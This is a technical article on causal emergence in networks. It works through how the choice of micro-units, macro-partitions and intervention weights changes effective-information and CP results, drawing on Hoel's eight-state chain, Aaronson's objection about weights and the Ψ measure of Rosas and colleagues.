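# How the choice of micro-units and macro-partitions changes causal emergence findings in networks

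## What causal emergence measures and what must be decided first

Causal emergence is a property some researchers attribute to complex systems. A system has it when a coarse description, which lumps many parts or conditions together, contains stronger cause-effect relations than a detailed one. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) gave the first mathematical account in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, using small simulated systems. Later researchers have looked for the effect in cellular automata, gene regulatory networks and brain scans. Whether they find it depends partly on the system and partly on what they decide before measuring, beginning with what to treat as the smallest unit.

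In a network of neurons, for example, an observer can record what every cell does from one moment to the next, or sort the cells into groups and record only whether each group is active. The group record has less detail and can be worked out from the cell record, yet it can show a more reliable causal pattern. Suppose a signal always makes one cell in a group fire, but chance determines which one. The signal's effect on any given cell is unpredictable, but its effect on the group is certain because the group always becomes active.

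Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, applies the same reasoning to a single neuron. An incoming signal does not determine the exact exchange of ions that follows, but it may reliably make the cell fire. In his example about causes, a thermostat reads 20°C. Many arrangements of the particles in the room would have produced that reading, so no single arrangement was necessary for it, but the temperature was. A coarse description can therefore gain by removing uncertainty about effects or overlap among causes.

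### From a system to a table of probabilities

A system's state is its complete condition at one moment, at the level of detail the analyst has chosen. Together, two neurons that can each be on or off have four possible states. The microscale is the most detailed description in an analysis, and a macroscale is any description with fewer states or units that the analyst computes from the microscale.

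The transition probability matrix (TPM) has one row for each present state and one column for each next state. Each entry is the probability of moving from the row's state to the column's state, so every row adds up to 1. If the next state depends only on the present one, the system is a Markov chain and the TPM describes it completely.

Each row records the result of an intervention, in which an analyst sets the system to that state, regardless of its previous state, and records what follows. This is usually written do(x), a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. Interventions can reveal what passive observation misses. If a gate copies its own value at every step and starts at 1, it stays at 1 forever, so watching it doesn't show what would happen after a 0. Setting it to 0 and 1 equally often shows that each value is both sufficient and necessary for its own continuation.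 The intervention distribution specifies how much weight each state gets, and the standard choice weights all states equally. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) analyzes only systems whose TPM is known exactly. For a real brain, the TPM would have to be estimated.

To move up a level, the analyst chooses a partition, a division of the micro states into blocks that do not overlap, and treats each block as one macro state. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) sets out the usual recipe. Every macro state gets equal weight, and setting the system to a macro state means setting it to each micro state in that block with equal probability. On the effect side, the probabilities of landing anywhere in a block add up. For blocks A and B, with |A| the number of micro states in A:

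P(B | do(A)) = (1/|A|) × the sum of P(b | a) over every a in A and every b in B

These numbers, one for each pair of blocks, make up the macro TPM.

### Scoring the table

The scores are calculated from entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. For a list of probabilities p, the entropy H is −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and log₂ n when n outcomes are equally likely. Effective information (EI) compares the average entropy of the individual rows with the entropy of the average row. The first measures how uncertain the effect remains once the cause is known, and the second measures how widely the effects spread when every state is equally likely to be the cause.

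EI = H(average row) − average of H(row)

This equals the mutual information between interventions and their effects. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, writes it equivalently as the average divergence of each row from the average row. This form shows that EI is high when setting different states leads to different effects.

Dividing by log₂ n, where n is the number of states, puts the two ingredients on a scale from 0 to 1:

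determinism = 1 − average of H(row) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(average row) / log₂ n

CP = determinism − degeneracy = EI / log₂ n

CP stands for causal primitives. Determinism is high when each cause has a predictable effect, and degeneracy is high when many causes lead to the same effects. Older papers call CP "effectiveness". In *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks*, Klein and Hoel (2019) leave determinism and degeneracy in bits and divide only at the end. Because of these differences, figures from different papers need checking before they are compared.

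Some very small chains show how the scores behave.

| Chain | Average of H(row) | H(average row) | EI (bits) | Determinism | Degeneracy | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, each moves to the other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two states, next state is a coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two states, both move to the same one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four states, three of them random among themselves | 1.19 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
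| The same chain with those three in one block | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The deterministic two-state chain scores 1 bit, the most that two states allow, and the coin toss scores 0. The third chain is not random, but it also scores 0 because its next state is the same whatever the intervention.

One of Hoel's 2016 examples is a four-state chain in which states 1, 2 and 3 each move to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 stays where it is. Grouping the first three states into one block gives a macro TPM with two states that each persist with certainty. EI rises from 0.81 to 1 bit and CP from 0.41 to 1. This is a simple case of causal emergence, and the gain comes entirely from removing the noise in transitions among states 1, 2 and 3.

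Causal emergence can occur without noise. Hoel also describes six on/off units that work as AND gates, each switching on only if both of its inputs were on a step earlier. The system is deterministic, but many of its 64 joint states lead to the same successors, so its degeneracy is 0.59 and its EI is 2.43 bits. The best macroscale has no degeneracy and an EI of 3 bits. Some chains cannot show emergence under either score. If all the rows of the TPM are identical, the rows of every macro TPM are identical too, and EI stays at 0. If every micro state leads with certainty to a different successor, CP is already 1 and no macroscale can raise it. More generally, CP can rise by at most 1 minus its microscale value.

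### Two versions of the theory

In the first version of the theory, causal emergence is the gain in EI from the microscale to a macroscale, and the analyst looks for the partition with the highest EI. The second version (*Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel, 2025 preprint; published in *Patterns*, January 2026) adds up the gains in CP along a path of partitions, each coarser than the one before. In one eight-state chain, CP rises from 0.66 to 1, a total gain that Hoel gives as 0.33. Jansma and Hoel extend the calculation from a single path to all paths.

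EI equals CP multiplied by log₂ n. In 2016 Hoel defended this size factor by comparing a two-position light switch with a dial that sets 256 levels of brightness. Both control their bulbs perfectly, so CP is 1 for each. EI is 1 bit for the switch and 8 bits for the dial, and Hoel argued that a measure of causal structure should reflect that difference.

By 2025 Hoel had dropped the factor. In the preprint he calls it unnecessary; in the published article he also argues that it obscures how causation changes across scales, because it varies with the number of states. EI also misses some apparently clear cases of emergence. Hoel's example is an eight-state chain in two classes of four, where each state moves at random within its own class. If the moves inside a class are equally likely, each row has an entropy of 2 bits and the average row has an entropy of 3 bits, so the micro EI is 1 bit.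 Grouping each class into a single block gives two blocks that persist forever. Their EI is also 1 bit, so EI shows no gain, while CP rises from one third to 1.

The explanation is in Hoel's 2016 paper, where he treats a TPM as a communication channel. He borrows the theorem that, if the rows are rearrangements of one another and the columns have equal totals, weighting the inputs equally already transmits as much information as the channel can carry. No macroscale can then have more EI than the microscale. The block chain meets that condition, so it could not count as emergent under the first version.

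The change makes emergence easier to find. Any partition into two or more blocks that raises EI must also raise CP, since the macro EI is larger and is divided by a smaller number. A partition can raise CP without raising EI, though, as the block chain shows. *Consilience in Causation*, which compares more than a dozen measures of causation, reports emergence under all of them and finds EI the most conservative. It seems better to treat the two versions as answers to different questions rather than one as a correction of the other. The dial still has more distinct effects than the switch, and Hoel lets analysts restore the size factor when they want to pick one scale with high CP and many states.

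### Three things called a network

The word "network" covers three different objects in this literature, and "node" changes its meaning with each.

In a state-transition diagram, each node is a state of the whole system, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one state to another. The diagram shows the transition probability matrix (TPM). A block of nodes is a set of states that the analyst treats as one.

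Klein and Hoel compute EI for a random walker on a graph. Each node is a place the walker can be, and the walker moves along outgoing links with probabilities proportional to their weights. Placing the walker on a node serves as the intervention do(x). They interpret EI as causal only where nodes and links represent real dynamics or interactions, and elsewhere as a structural property of hypothetical walkers. Their data include co-authorship and hyperlink graphs, but they keep the name "causal emergence" because the mathematics is the same.

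In a network of interacting units, a node is a component, such as a neuron or a logic gate, with its own condition. The network's state is the joint condition of all its components. In their survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn against confusing such a network with a causal graph in Pearl's theory. The nodes of a causal graph are also variables, but the graph normally has no time steps or loops, whereas theories of causal emergence use Markov dynamics, which have both.

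Three on/off neurons show how much these descriptions differ. As interacting units, they form three nodes with eight joint states. The state-transition diagram of the same system has eight nodes, one for each joint state, and its EI can reach 3 bits. The walker graph has three nodes and three states, so its EI cannot exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and it cannot represent two neurons firing at once. Three states allow 5 partitions, while eight allow 4,140. Merging two neurons also differs from merging two states, because it needs a rule for summarising the pair, such as "on if either is on". Many partitions of the eight joint states do not correspond to any grouping of neurons.

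### The decisions

None of the formulas above selects a partition. Yuan and colleagues note that the analyst must either fix a coarse-graining beforehand or derive one by maximising EI, and *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats the selection as part of the theory. The choice of partition can lower or raise CP. In a six-state chain from Jansma and Hoel, CP is 0.63 at the microscale, 0.13 under one grouping into three blocks, and 0.84 under another three-block grouping. The analyst must make five decisions, each of which limits the later ones.

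1. The micro-units. The analyst decides what the smallest parts are and which conditions they can be in. If a finer description would have been deterministic and free of overlap, the noise that a macroscale later removes may have entered here. A rival measure, Ψ, depends on this decision even more directly, because it subtracts what each micro-unit separately carries about the macro-variable's future.

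2. The allowed macro descriptions. The candidates may be blocks of states, blocks of units, longer time steps or models that leave some parts out, and graphs have several types of macro-node, the single node that replaces a group. It is also possible to coarse-grain the causes and leave the effects in full detail. Hoel's second version discards any macroscale whose dynamics do not match those of the microscale.

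3. The search method. A computer can check every partition of eight states. For a graph of a few hundred nodes Klein and Hoel use a greedy algorithm, which merges nodes as long as EI keeps rising and can miss the best grouping.

4. The intervention weights. Equal weights at the macroscale are unequal weights at the microscale. In the four-state chain they move state 4 from a weight of one quarter to one half, which by itself lifts the micro EI from 0.81 to 1 bit.

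5. The comparison for robustness. The analyst decides which of the earlier choices to vary, and what has to stay the same for the finding to stand: the existence of a gain, its size, or the particular blocks that produce it. A gain can persist under a new set of weights while the best partition changes, and a claim that certain neurons form a natural group would not survive that.

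## One eight-state system under different partitions

Hoel's first example of causal emergence in *When the map is better than the territory* resembles the four-state chain but has eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, the system moves to each of those seven states with probability 1/7. Once in state 8, it stays there. Because states 1 to 7 have the same transition probabilities, a short calculation covers all 4,140 partitions of the eight states.

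At the microscale, each of the seven random rows has an entropy of log₂ 7, or 2.807 bits, and the row for state 8 has an entropy of 0, so the average is 2.456 bits. Averaging the rows themselves gives a distribution with 1/8 in every column, which has an entropy of 3 bits. EI is the difference, 0.544 bits (Hoel prints 0.55), and dividing it by log₂ 8 gives a CP of 0.181. Degeneracy is 0, so the low CP is due entirely to noise.

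The most obvious grouping puts states 1 to 7 in one block and leaves state 8 by itself. Each group always leads back to itself, so EI is 1 bit and CP is 1. Hoel found this partition by searching all the possible ones.

Taking state 7 out of the large block gives the partition {1–6}, {7}, {8}. From either {1–6} or {7}, the next state is in {1–6} with probability 6/7 and is state 7 with probability 1/7. Two of the three causes now have identical effects, and those effects are uncertain again. EI drops to 0.918 bits and CP to 0.579, both still higher than at the microscale.

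Splitting the chain into {1–4} and {5–8} gives an EI and CP of only 0.015, even though this partition has as many blocks as the best one. From {1–4}, the system returns to {1–4} with probability 4/7. States 5, 6 and 7 each lead to {5–8} with probability 3/7, and state 8 always stays there, so the average probability of returning to {5–8} is also 4/7. Both rows of the transition matrix are therefore close to 50/50.

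### A rule for every partition

Suppose a partition has m blocks and one of them contains only state 8. Let q be the list of probabilities of landing in each of the other m − 1 blocks. A block of s states has probability s/7, and this is the same whichever of states 1 to 7 the system starts from. So m − 1 rows of the macro TPM are identical, all equal to q, and the remaining row leads to state 8 with certainty. With a weight of 1/m on each block:

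average of H(row) = (1 − 1/m) × H(q)

H(average row) = h(1/m) + (1 − 1/m) × H(q)

Here h(p) is the entropy of a biased coin that lands heads with probability p, or −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The second line divides the uncertainty about the next macro state into two parts: whether it is state 8, and if not, which of the other blocks it is. Subtracting the first line from the second removes H(q) and leaves

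EI = h(1/m)

The formula does not depend on the sizes of the blocks. All 63 three-block partitions that keep state 8 alone have 0.918 bits of effective information, including {1–6}, {7}, {8} and {1–4}, {5–7}, {8}. The formula also holds for the microscale, where m = 8.

| Blocks (m) | Partitions with state 8 alone | All partitions with m blocks | EI = h(1/m), state 8 alone | CP, state 8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
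| 8 (microscale) | 1 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.181 |
| 7 | 21 | 28 | 0.592 | 0.211 |
| 6 | 140 | 266 | 0.650 | 0.251 |
| 5 | 350 | 1,050 | 0.722 | 0.311 |
| 4 | 301 | 1,701 | 0.811 | 0.406 |
| 3 | 63 | 966 | 0.918 | 0.579 |
| 2 | 1 | 127 | 1 | 1 |

Apart from the microscale itself, the table has 876 partitions that keep state 8 alone, and every one of them beats the microscale.

None of the remaining 3,263 partitions, which group state 8 with other states, shows emergence. If state 8 shares its block with one other state, setting the system to that block puts it in state 8 only half the time. The block then leads back to itself with probability 4/7, and the other blocks lead to it with probability 1/7. With two partners, these probabilities are 11/21 and 2/7, and the gap keeps shrinking as the block grows. The highest EI among these partitions is 0.152 bits, for two-block partitions such as {1–6},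 {7, 8}. CP is never larger than EI when there are two or more blocks, so these partitions show no emergence on CP either. Exactly 876 partitions, about a fifth of the total, therefore show emergence under either version of the theory.

That fifth is spread unevenly across block counts. Three quarters of the seven-block partitions beat the microscale, but only slightly. Just one of the 127 two-block partitions beats it, with the largest gain of any partition. Of the others, 119 score below 0.05. An analyst who picked a two-block partition at random would almost certainly conclude that the chain has no useful macroscale.

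Hoel also generalises the chain to n states, n − 1 of which move at random among themselves. The two-block EI is 1 bit for every n, while the micro EI is h(1/n), which falls from 0.081 bits at 100 states to 0.011 bits at 1,000 and tends to 0. Causal emergence in this family therefore approaches 1 bit as n grows.

### Where the gain comes from

The rule works because each step of this chain preserves only whether the system was in state 8. EI is therefore the uncertainty about that yes-or-no fact before the step. If the analyst sets the system to state 8 with total weight w, this uncertainty is the binary entropy h(w). Equal weights on the eight micro states give w = 1/8, while equal weights on the two blocks give w = 1/2, where h peaks. The gain of 0.456 bits is h(1/2) − h(1/8).

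As in the four-state chain, changing only the weights has the same effect. With a weight of 1/2 on state 8 and 1/14 on each of the other seven states, the micro EI is 1 bit. The EI is also 1 bit if the analyst groups only the causes and records the effects in full detail, as *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* allows. Hoel gives another eight-state example, in which no states are merged. Six states jump anywhere at random and two stay put, which gives an EI of 0.63 bits. A model that leaves out the six noisy states has an EI of 1 bit, because each of the two reliable states now gets half the weight.

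Hoel acknowledges that choosing a macro model warps the intervention distribution, and he compares the result to a code that uses more of a channel's capacity. This chain's capacity, the most information it can carry under any input weights, is 1 bit, and the two-block partition reaches it.

An analyst could also keep the original weights. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* treats a coarse-graining as a map from distributions over micro states to distributions over macro states. This map turns the uniform micro weights into 7/8 on {1–7} and 1/8 on state 8. With these inherited weights, w is always 1/8 and EI is 0.544 bits for all 877 partitions that keep state 8 alone, so the 876 gains disappear.

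This holds for other systems too. The data processing inequality is a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The macro cause and effect are processed versions of the micro cause and effect, so if one experiment produces both descriptions, the macro pair cannot share more information than the micro pair.

A partition into blocks of equal size can therefore never raise EI. With equal blocks, the inherited weights are the same as the equal macro weights, so the inequality applies directly. This is why {1–4}, {5–8} gains nothing from a change of weights. It is also a shorter explanation of why the chain of two classes of four showed no emergence under the first version of the theory.

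| Description | EI, equal weights | EI, inherited weights | CP, equal weights | CP, inherited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscale | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| {1–7}, {8} | 1 | 0.544 | 1 | 0.544 |
| {1–6}, {7}, {8} | 0.918 | 0.544 | 0.579 | 0.343 |
| {1–6}, {7, 8} | 0.152 | 0.121 | 0.152 | 0.121 |
| {1–4}, {5–8} | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

### The dispute over the weights

Hoel published the journal version of his paper in April 2017. In June, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the whole result was a "normalization issue". In his chain, which differs slightly from Hoel's, states 1 to 7 all go to state 1, so there is overlap but no noise. The micro EI is the same 0.54 bits, because the outcome again shows only whether the system was in state 8.

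Aaronson objects that Hoel insists on uniform weights at both levels even though they are incompatible. Uniform weights on the micro states produce non-uniform weights on the macro states, since some macro states contain more micro states than others. If the weights at the two levels have to agree, knowing the micro state always predicts the future at least as well as knowing a summary of it, because anyone who has the micro state can compute the summary.

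Hoel's paper had already suggested that nature may itself drive a system with weights that happen to match a macroscale. In the eight-state chain, a disturbance would have to put the system in state 8 half the time to do this, though any frequency between 1/8 and 7/8 would give more than 0.544 bits. Aaronson answered that unknown influences could produce many other distributions over the macro states, so the possibility doesn't single out the uniform one. Yuan and colleagues report a related criticism, that nobody has given an empirical reason to prefer uniform weights to others.

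In a fuller reply in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel compares EI to a randomised trial. To test a light switch, an experimenter flips it up and down equally often, so that the result reflects only the effect of each position. A trial of tumour treatments works the same way, and nobody expects it to correspond to a set of trials on the micro states that make up each treatment. Hoel thinks each scale should have its own trial. With inherited weights, the experimenter would have to count the atomic arrangements behind "up" and "down" before saying how strongly the switch controls the bulb.

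Two of the chains already described show this effect. The two-block description of the chain with two classes of four has the same macro TPM as {1–7}, {8}, because in both, each block leads back to itself with certainty. With inherited weights, the first has an EI of 1 bit, since its blocks are equal in size, while {1–7}, {8} has only 0.544 bits. The scores differ because of how many micro states each block contains, which is odd if the aim is to know what a macro state does when somebody brings it about.

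Hoel also argues in the reply that under other weights the measure would no longer break down into determinism, degeneracy and size. This argument is weaker, because determinism and degeneracy can both be defined for any set of weights by using those weights in the averages. Their difference, multiplied by log₂ n, is still the mutual information between causes and effects. Its value changes, and it is no longer called EI, which by definition uses uniform weights.

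He also considers a system of four elements in which the macro model leaves out one, D. Using identical interventions at both scales would mean leaving D out of the microscale too, so the microscale would no longer be the most detailed description. This counts against copying the macro weights down to the microscale, but less so against Aaronson's actual proposal, which starts from the full micro distribution and carries it up.

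Aaronson posted a five-page response that Hoel had sent him and kept to his position. He seems right to reject the claim that a macroscale holds more information about the system's next state than the microscale does. The 0.456-bit difference comes from comparing two different experiments on one mechanism. Using the same experiment at both scales gives a tie, at 0.544 bits for one experiment and 1 bit for the other. Hoel's defence supports the narrower claim that an experiment designed around the macro states gets more information from this chain than one designed around the micro states. That can matter to someone deciding what to intervene on, but it doesn't make the micro description any less informative. Hoel also grants that nobody has proved EI to be the uniquely right measure.

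### Other measures and other weights

One way around the dispute is to ask whether emergence depends on EI at all. *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022), the preprint of *Consilience in Causation*, applies its measures under three intervention distributions. The usual one weights all states equally. The observational distribution weights each state by how often the system visits it in the long run. The local distribution, which Comolatti and Hoel favour, weights only states that differ from the actual one in a few binary digits.

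The test system has 16 micro states in two groups of eight. Comolatti and Hoel vary how random and how overlapping the micro transitions between the groups are, but at the macroscale the system always switches from one group to the other. They find emergence under every measure, and it is strongest where the micro transitions are noisy. The only combination of measure and distribution that shows none is overall EI under the observational distribution.

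That exception is an instance of Aaronson's point. In their model, the long-run frequency of each macrostate is the sum of the long-run frequencies of its microstates, so the data processing inequality rules out a gain in mutual information. Comolatti and Hoel reply that mutual information under observed frequencies is not traditionally a causal measure, and that some individual transitions still gain even though the average does not. The eight-state chain has no such transitions. With inherited weights, knowing the current state makes the next state log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits, less surprising for a move within states 1 to 7, and 3 bits less surprising when state 8 returns to itself. Both figures are the same in all 877 partitions.

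Observed frequencies fail in this chain for the same reason they fail with the self-copying gate. A system that starts in state 3 never reaches state 8. Aaronson's proposal avoids this problem because it begins with uniform interventions on the micro states.

The wider finding of Comolatti and Hoel does hold in the eight-state chain. One of their measures, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, subtracts the probability of an effect when its cause is absent from the probability when it is present. State 1 leads to state 1 with probability 1/7. If the system is set to one of the other seven states, the probability is 6/49, so the difference is only 1/49. For state 8 leading to itself, the difference is 1. Averaged over all transitions, the microscale scores 0.143. The partition {1–7}, {8} scores 1. Equal and inherited weights give the same score because each block has only one alternative. The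 poor partition {1–4}, {5–8} scores 0.020, below the microscale.

Part of this rise comes from the change of target, since landing exactly on state 1 is unlikely but landing somewhere in {1–7} is certain. Any measure built on the probability of the effect will tend to be higher for a broader effect, provided the cause reliably produces it and the alternatives don't. Agreement among a dozen such measures is therefore less independent support than it appears, as Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge when they trace all the measures back to sufficiency and necessity. The agreement does show that emergence in their sense doesn't depend only on uniform weights.

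### What a gain in CP means

The second version of the theory uses CP, which behaves differently in this dispute. With inherited weights, the partition {1–7}, {8} has the same 0.544 bits as the microscale, but the maximum is 1 bit for two states and 3 bits for eight. CP divides the bits by this maximum, so it rises from 0.544/3 = 0.181 to 0.544/1 = 0.544. All 876 partitions still gain CP, and under inherited weights the gain depends only on how much the divisor falls.

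The grouping raises determinism from 0.181 to 1, because the noise among states 1 to 7 no longer creates uncertainty about effects. It also raises degeneracy from 0 to 0.456, because seven interventions in eight now lead to the same block. The increase in degeneracy offsets part of the gain in determinism.

Hoel presents this robustness as an advantage of the 2025 theory. He still recommends uniform weights at every scale, but his theory no longer needs them to detect emergence. Jansma and Hoel also keep uniform weights, arguing that carrying up the micro weights would reduce the macro analysis to observing a micro experiment. They too claim that the existence of emergence does not depend on uniform weights, and the eight-state chain supports this. But the weights do change the size of the gain, which is 0.819 with equal weights and 0.362 with inherited ones. In the 1,000-state version, CP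 is 0.001 at the microscale. The two-block CP is 1 with equal weights, which is nearly the largest gain possible, and 0.011 with inherited weights, which is almost no gain.

The choice of divisor also changes the result. Channel efficiency, which Hoel's earlier paper mentions, divides the information by the entropy of the inputs actually used. For {1–7}, {8} with inherited weights, the information and the entropy are both 0.544 bits, so the efficiency is 1. CP divides by log₂ 2, which would be the entropy if both blocks were used equally often, and gives 0.544.

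So under inherited weights, a rise in CP means that the coarse description has fewer distinctions and that a larger share of them affect what happens next. A purely lossless compression would have this effect, which is awkward for a theory in which macroscales are meant to add something beyond compression. A lossy grouping can also raise CP.

Hoel's paper includes a variant of the chain that shows this. State 8 still transitions only to itself, but states 1 to 7 now have different probabilities of moving to one another. Some never move to certain states, and state 2 returns to itself with probability 3/7. The micro EI is 0.81 bits, and the best partition is still {1–7}, {8}, with an EI of 1 bit. With inherited weights, that partition has an EI of only 0.544 bits, about a third less than the micro EI, because it discards the differences among states 1 to 7. CP still doubles, from 0.27 to 0.54.

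Whether that counts as an improvement depends on what the description is for. It loses information needed to predict the exact next state, but nothing needed to find an intervention that keeps the system out of state 8 every time. CP increases with that kind of reliability, so an analyst who reports a gain in CP should probably also report the change in bits.

### Two groupings with the same number of blocks

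In the eight-state chain, it is easy to see which state to leave ungrouped. The right grouping is less obvious in Jansma and Hoel's six-state chain, which has 203 possible partitions, 90 of them with three blocks. One three-block grouping, which Jansma and Hoel describe as generic, lowers determinism and reduces CP from 0.63 to 0.13. Another raises CP to 0.84 by pairing the states so that determinism rises, degeneracy falls, and each pair mostly leads back to itself.

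The divisor is log₂ 3 in both cases, so the difference between 0.13 and 0.84 is due entirely to which states share a block. The number of blocks alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a macroscale is good. An analyst who tried only the generic grouping would have reported that coarse-graining damages this system.

Multiplying CP by log₂ n turns these scores back into EI, which is about 1.63 bits for the microscale, 0.21 for the generic grouping and 1.33 for the pairs. The pairs have less EI than the microscale, as they must when blocks are equal in size. Equal block sizes also make equal and inherited weights coincide, so the pairs' CP is 0.84 under both and Aaronson's objection about weights doesn't apply. Moving to the pairs loses about 0.3 bits of EI, but the maximum possible EI, log₂ n, falls by a full bit. The grouping would therefore show no emergence under the first version of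 the theory, but it shows a CP gain of 0.21 under the second.

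## How the definition of the micro-units changes the result

The states of the eight-state chain were given. In a network of interacting units, the analyst has to define them by choosing which quantities count as separate units and which states each unit can be in, and there is usually more than one way to do this. For example, an analyst can describe two on/off neurons by the state of each, or by the state of the first and whether the second matches it. Both descriptions cover the same four joint states, and each determines the other. EI over the joint states is the same for both, but measures that add up the contributions of single units can differ.

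### What a relabelling leaves unchanged

A one-to-one relabelling gives each joint state its own new name, which only reorders the rows and columns of the TPM. Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the probabilities, so EI, determinism, degeneracy and CP stay the same. The scores of the macroscales also stay the same, because every partition of the old names corresponds to exactly one partition of the new ones. The eight states of the earlier chain can be written as patterns of three on/off units in 40,320 ways, and 876 partitions show emergence under every one of them.

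This protection doesn't extend to adding a unit, dropping one or measuring one more finely, because these change the list of states rather than relabel it. Continuous quantities are also a problem, because equal weighting depends on the scale. If an analyst spreads interventions evenly over an activity x between 0 and 1, half of them fall below x = 0.5. If the analyst spreads them evenly over x² instead, half fall below about x = 0.71.

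### Adding up single units

Let U and V be two bits that swap values at every step, so that U′ = V and V′ = U, where the prime marks the next step. Each of the four joint states leads to a different next state, so EI is 2 bits and CP is 1.

The same system can have the units X = U and Y = U xor V, where Y is 1 if U and V differ and 0 if they match. Swapping U and V doesn't change whether they differ, so Y′ = Y. The next value of X is the old value of V, which equals X xor Y. EI is still 2 bits.

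Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, introduced measures based on single connections. They set all units in one layer of a neural network to random values and compute the EI between that layer and the next. They also compute the information that each input unit carries about each output unit and add up the results. They call this sum "sensitivity" when they treat each connection independently of the rest of the network. They measure degeneracy, the information lost because connections overlap, as sensitivity minus EI.

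With U and V as the units, two connections carry 1 bit each and the other two carry none, so the sum is 2 bits and the difference from EI is 0. With X and Y, the result depends on whether the other input varies while a connection is tested. If it varies at random, neither X nor Y alone helps predict X′, and only the connection from Y to Y′ carries information. If it stays fixed, X and Y each determine X′ completely.

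| Quantity (bits) | Units U, V | Units X, Y |
|---|---|---|
| EI over joint states | 2 | 2 |
| Sum over single connections, other input random | 2 | 1 |
| That sum minus EI | 0 | −1 |
| Sum over single connections, other input fixed | 2 | 3 |
| That sum minus EI | 0 | 1 |

The system is the same in all four cases, but "sensitivity minus EI" falls from 0 to −1 with random inputs and rises to 1 with fixed inputs. The value of −1 makes no sense as an amount of overlap, which cannot be negative.

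Mattsson and colleagues also use the version with random inputs, which they call EI_parts. They subtract it from EI to measure how much units act jointly, and they note that the result can be negative. For the swap, this measure is 0 in one set of units and 1 bit in the other. Taking individual neurons as the units, they found higher values in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits than in networks trained to classify iris flowers, and they conclude that the harder task requires more joint effects.

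### The measure Ψ

Other researchers define emergence in terms of how the system is divided into units. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) consider a macro-variable M computed from the system's present state, possibly with some noise. They call M causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single unit carries.

The theory rests on partial information decomposition, which divides the information that several sources provide about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with eyesight in *Greater than the parts*. Information about colour is redundant because either eye alone can provide it, but some information about depth is synergistic because it requires both eyes together. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent macro-variable exactly when its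 units carry synergistic information about its future.

Computing the full decomposition is impractical for more than a few units, because the number of terms grows faster than exponentially. They therefore offer a simpler test for a macro-variable that the analyst already has in mind:

Ψ = I(M; M′) − [I(X₁; M′) + I(X₂; M′) + … + I(Xₙ; M′)]

I stands for mutual information, and X₁ to Xₙ are the units at the present step. Ψ is the mutual information between M and its own future, minus the sum of the mutual information between each unit and that future.

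A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence. Any information about M′ that a single unit carries appears in the bracket at least once, so if M carries more than the whole bracket, some of its information must be absent from every single unit. A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because when several units carry the same information, the formula subtracts it several times. This can push Ψ below zero even if M also carries information that no single unit does.

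A simplified version of their first example shows how much the result depends on the units. Take two bits, A and B, with parity P = A xor B. At each step, B takes a new random value and A takes whatever value keeps P the same. All four joint states are equally likely. The macro-variable is P, which predicts its own future perfectly, so I(P; P′) is 1 bit. Neither A nor B alone gives any information about P, so Ψ is also 1 bit.

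If the units are P and B, P carries the whole bit, so the bracket equals 1 and Ψ is 0. A Ψ of 0 can be inconclusive, but a proof by Rosas and colleagues rules out emergence here. They show that a macro-variable cannot be emergent if it is a deterministic function of a single unit, and this macro-variable is one of the units. The change of units therefore removes the emergence, although the transition probabilities between joint states stay the same. For both sets of units, EI is 1 bit and CP is 0.5, and grouping the states by parity raises CP to 1.

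They describe a property like this as "a sort of statistical ghost" because it persists even though no unit influences it or is influenced by it. When the micro-units are P and B, the same property is an ordinary bit that copies itself.

Rosas and colleagues offer a partial safeguard by testing, at order k, whether M carries information that no group of k or fewer units carries. At that order, Ψ subtracts the contributions of groups of k units. The parity of two bits fails the test at order 2 because the pair A and B determines it, while the parity of ten bits passes at every order up to 9. The test shows whether a finding depends on very small units, but it only groups the analyst's original units and does not mix them into new ones.

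### Units in recorded data

The choice of units matters in practice for brain recordings. Rosas and colleagues analysed recordings of a macaque's brain activity, made with 64 electrodes while the animal reached for objects. They treated the electrodes as the units and the part of the signal that predicted the monkey's wrist position as the macro-variable. Ψ was 1.275 over intervals of 8 milliseconds and remained positive for intervals of up to about 0.2 seconds.

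An electrode isn't a natural part of a brain, and it may pick up several sources at once. Suppose that one source, S, has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value a step later, and that another source, N, is fresh noise of the same strength at every step. One electrode records S + N and the other records only N. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers S, which serves as the macro-variable. If both sources are normally distributed, S carries 1.20 bits about its own next value, the first electrode carries 0.37 bits about that value, and the second carries none. Ψ is therefore 0.82 bits with the electrodes as units and 0 with the sources as units. Nobody has shown that the macaque result arose this way, but Rosas and colleagues list the effect of changing the units as an open question and suggest the mixing of brain signals as a case to study.

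They also tested the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. In a grid of 225 cells, with the types of moving pattern as the macro-variable, they found a Ψ of 0.58. The choice of units is easier to defend here because the game's rules refer to individual cells.

When Ψ is calculated from recorded data, it depends on how often the system visits each state, which Hoel considers a flaw in a causal measure. Mediano and colleagues reply that the same formulas can be interpreted causally if the probabilities come from interventions and certain technical conditions hold, and that otherwise the results concern prediction. Rosas and colleagues object that EI weights all states equally and so can include transitions that the system never makes.

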